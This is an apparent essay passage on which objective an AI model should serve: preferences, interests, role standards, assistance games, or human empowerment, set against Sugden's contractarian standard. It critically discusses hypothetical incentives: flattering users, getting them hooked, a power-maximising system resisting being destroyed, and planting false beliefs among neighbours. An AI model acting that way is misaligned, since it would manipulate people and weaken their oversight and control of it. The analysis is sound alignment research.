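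How much a system could gain by changing the person depends on which of these targets it is scored on. It can shift Nadia's revealed preferences with a few weeks of quizzes. Telling her that her Spanish is superb doesn't improve it, so an assistant judged on her education would gain nothing by flattering her. This makes interests a more robust objective than wants or moods, but only if the designer measures them without relying on her opinion. The drawback is that someone else decides what counts as good for her, which both Kahneman and Sugden were reluctant to let officials do.

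### What a good assistant would do

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that a system is aligned with someone when it satisfies that person's preferences as fully as possible. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often in response to the situation, so preferences are not basic facts about a person. Training a system on someone's reward function assumes that their preferences are complete, stay fixed and don't depend on context. When preferences change or conflict, it is unclear what satisfying them means.

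They would still let a system learn rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one thing off against another. For broader uses, they want AI systems to follow standards suited to their social roles. A general assistant should do what a good assistant would do, and everyone with a stake in the role should help negotiate what that is.

Suppose Nadia asks for the answers to her Spanish homework. A translation tool should probably provide them, whereas a tutor might first ask her to try, because their roles differ even though her preference is the same. Role-based standards also let us object to flattery regardless of how she feels about it afterwards. A tutor who tells every student that their Spanish is superb is doing the job badly, even if the students are happy.

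This is a big advantage over the objectives that the assistant could satisfy by changing Nadia. But many roles have no agreed standard for difficult cases. Some people would expect a good personal trainer to nudge Diana, and others would expect the trainer to wait until she asks. If the trainer's clients settle the question by saying what they want from a trainer, we are again relying on preferences, this time to set the standard.

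People's preferences may belong in the choice of standards for how a system should treat them, because people can agree on those standards before the system has had a chance to influence them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the standards to promote mutual benefit among people whose values differ. This is close to Sugden's contractarian approach, although he applies it to markets and not to how a particular assistant should behave.

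### Systems that stay unsure what people want

The best defence of satisfied preferences as a standard is that flattery and induced wants arise from treating evidence of a preference as the preference itself. Nadia may click on the quiz every evening and still prefer an assistant that had never got her hooked. If the system's goal is to satisfy that preference, and it treats clicks only as evidence, getting her to click more doesn't achieve the goal.

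Researchers have formalised this idea as the *assistance game*. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a game in which a person and a machine act together to maximise a reward that only the person knows. The machine has to work out what the person wants while helping them get it.

Uncertainty can make such a system appropriately careful. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that its user wants to delete some old photos. Deleting them is worth 1 if the user wants that and −20 if not, so the expected value of deleting them without asking is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. If asking takes time worth 0.1, the expected value of asking first is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The assistant therefore asks, which it would have no reason to do if it were certain what the user wanted.

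This approach looks right for most of an assistant's daily work, such as sorting photos or booking trains, because the user's preferences barely change. It is less helpful when the system's own actions change what the person wants. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that assistance games require a true utility function that the system can identify. Sugden makes the same objection to corrected preferences. Bob's case is harder still, because the system already has complete information about what both versions of him want, so further questions about his preferences would add nothing. A defender could let a person's current preferences block attempts to change them, but that would protect Bob the conspiracy theorist as much as natural Bob.

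### Maximising what people are able to do

Some researchers avoid the question of which wants to satisfy by giving the system a different objective. *AvE* (2020) compares two robots helping a person get down a cluttered hallway, one that clears a path and one that carries the person. Both get the person to the end, but only the first leaves them free to go somewhere else. The paper's method rewards an assistant for increasing the person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much their actions affect what happens next, so the assistant doesn't need to know where they are going.

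Researchers measure empowerment in bits. A person who can reliably bring about any one of four outcomes has two bits, and a person whose actions make no difference has none.

Ellis and colleagues used this idea to train a language model as a coding assistant. They took programs that people had written and used a model to estimate how predictable each stretch of text was. Suppose the probabilities of the next four words are 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The probability of the whole stretch falls from 0.95 to 0.86, then 0.68, then 0.21. If the threshold is 0.5, the assistant learns to write the first three words and stop, because the fourth probably involves a decision that it should leave to the programmer.

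In a study of 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but people accepted them 31% more often and deleted less of what they accepted. This is encouraging evidence that a system can be useful without a model of what its user wants. But the study was small, and it evaluated the assistant partly by users' preferences, the standard its training was supposed to replace.

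Heitzig and Potham propose a more general objective, which draws on Sen's work on capabilities. For each goal a person might have, the system estimates C, the chance that they would achieve it if they tried, with a discount for delay. A person's power is then:

I = log₂ ΣC²

The sum covers goals people might have as well as those they do have, so getting Nadia hooked on a quiz adds nothing to it. Squaring C favours reliability, so someone who can achieve either of two goals for certain has one bit of power, whereas someone with a 50% chance at each of four goals has zero.

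The formula can favour a shorter menu, because people make more mistakes when they have more options. In one version of the model, a person picks the one they want from a list of k options with probability e^β ÷ (e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. These are the results when β is 3.

| Options on the list | Chance of getting the one they want | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.8 bits |
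| 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits |
| 50 | 29% | 2.1 bits |

A system that maximised power would offer about 19 options. Sugden would object, because the list of 50 could contain all 19 and 31 more. A customer might object that 19 is too many, since they would get the wrong one almost half the time. Designers can shorten the list by giving more weight to reliability, but then they have to decide how much reliability a person should want.

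The objective would lead the system to behave well in some ways. For example, if people give the wrong order 10% of the time, then under certain assumptions the system asks for one confirmation before doing something irreversible. But Heitzig and Potham also identify less welcome incentives. The system would usually let people pause it but would try to stop them from destroying it, because losing it would permanently reduce what they can do. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them achieve more. For instance, neighbours might all help repair a shared road because each wrongly believed that the others had promised to.

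So a system can have an incentive to manipulate people even when it has no stake in what they want. The result also depends on which possible goals the designers include. If each of forty similar films counts as a separate goal, signing Nadia up for a streaming service might look better than teaching her Spanish. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient choice of goals could lead to wishful thinking and call for independent attempts to make the approach fail.

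Empowering one person can also disempower another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of an assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving fewer for everyone else. They simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a grid to increase one user's empowerment. In 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the conditions, a bystander ended up with less influence than under a comparison assistant.

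Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power would discourage this. With one reasonable setting, if two people each have one bit of power, no gain to one can make up for the other losing that bit. This is closer than adding up benefits to Sugden's concern for each person separately. It may be too strict for a shared office, where almost any booking takes a room from somebody else.

### Sugden's standard as a limit on a system

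Sugden designed his standard for markets and public policies, so extending it to AI takes guesswork. He would probably not want a machine to maximise a measure of opportunity. He accepts that nobody can measure opportunity directly, and a machine that managed people's options for them would resemble the benevolent planner he declines to advise. His standard works better as a limit on what a system may do while it pursues some other goal, such as carrying out its user's requests.

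One such limit would require the system to keep people's options open. Heitzig and Potham mention a similar requirement, that people's long-term power never fall below its starting level, but warn that this may be impossible to achieve. A strict version would stop an assistant from doing almost anything, since booking a train uses up money that could have paid for something else. A more workable rule is that the system may close an option only when the person asks it to. This would prevent the assistant from cancelling Nadia's bookings on its own initiative, but let her cancel them herself.

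The system would also have to let people revise their aims. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. A system that followed her initial preferences would refuse. Sugden's responsible agent treats both requests as her own, which favours placing the order. But Alice asked for the refusal, so hers may be one of the cases where Sugden concedes that his criterion needs amending. A sensible assistant could ask her at the start whether she wants a refusal, a reminder or a day's delay, and how she can change her mind.

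Neither rule stops the assistant from flattering Nadia or getting her hooked on the quiz, because she can still do everything she could do before. Sugden's criterion doesn't depend on why people want things, which is a serious weakness when the system that profits from satisfying their wants also created them. Competition may not help either, since a rival can attract Nadia only if she still wants to leave.

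A further rule against steering people would fill this gap, but it is hard to state. Constrained real-time reward is a precise version that forbids a system to change how a person develops, but it is too strict, because any good teacher changes what students want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest governing the influence instead of forbidding it. They want designers to ensure that people's preferences develop coherently, from good information and without manipulation, in ways people endorse on reflection. Sugden's standard lacks this protection against manipulation. But Sugden would ask why people's preferences need to be coherent, and who decides that they have developed well.

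Sugden's contractarian approach suggests a better test, which is whether the person would agree to the influence beforehand. Diana might tell her trainer in the morning to nudge her that evening, however much she complains. Natural Bob would presumably never ask a machine to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The test distinguishes these two cases even though their numbers are identical, and nobody has to decide whether exercise is good for Diana.

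A system has to get permission before it influences someone, but one that talks to them every day could use those conversations to persuade them to give it. A training app could spend a week making Diana feel guilty about the sofa before asking for her consent. Asking her when she first sets up the app, and letting her withdraw permission at any time, would reduce this risk. The risk would remain for someone who has grown up with such assistants and has never formed a view of them without their influence.
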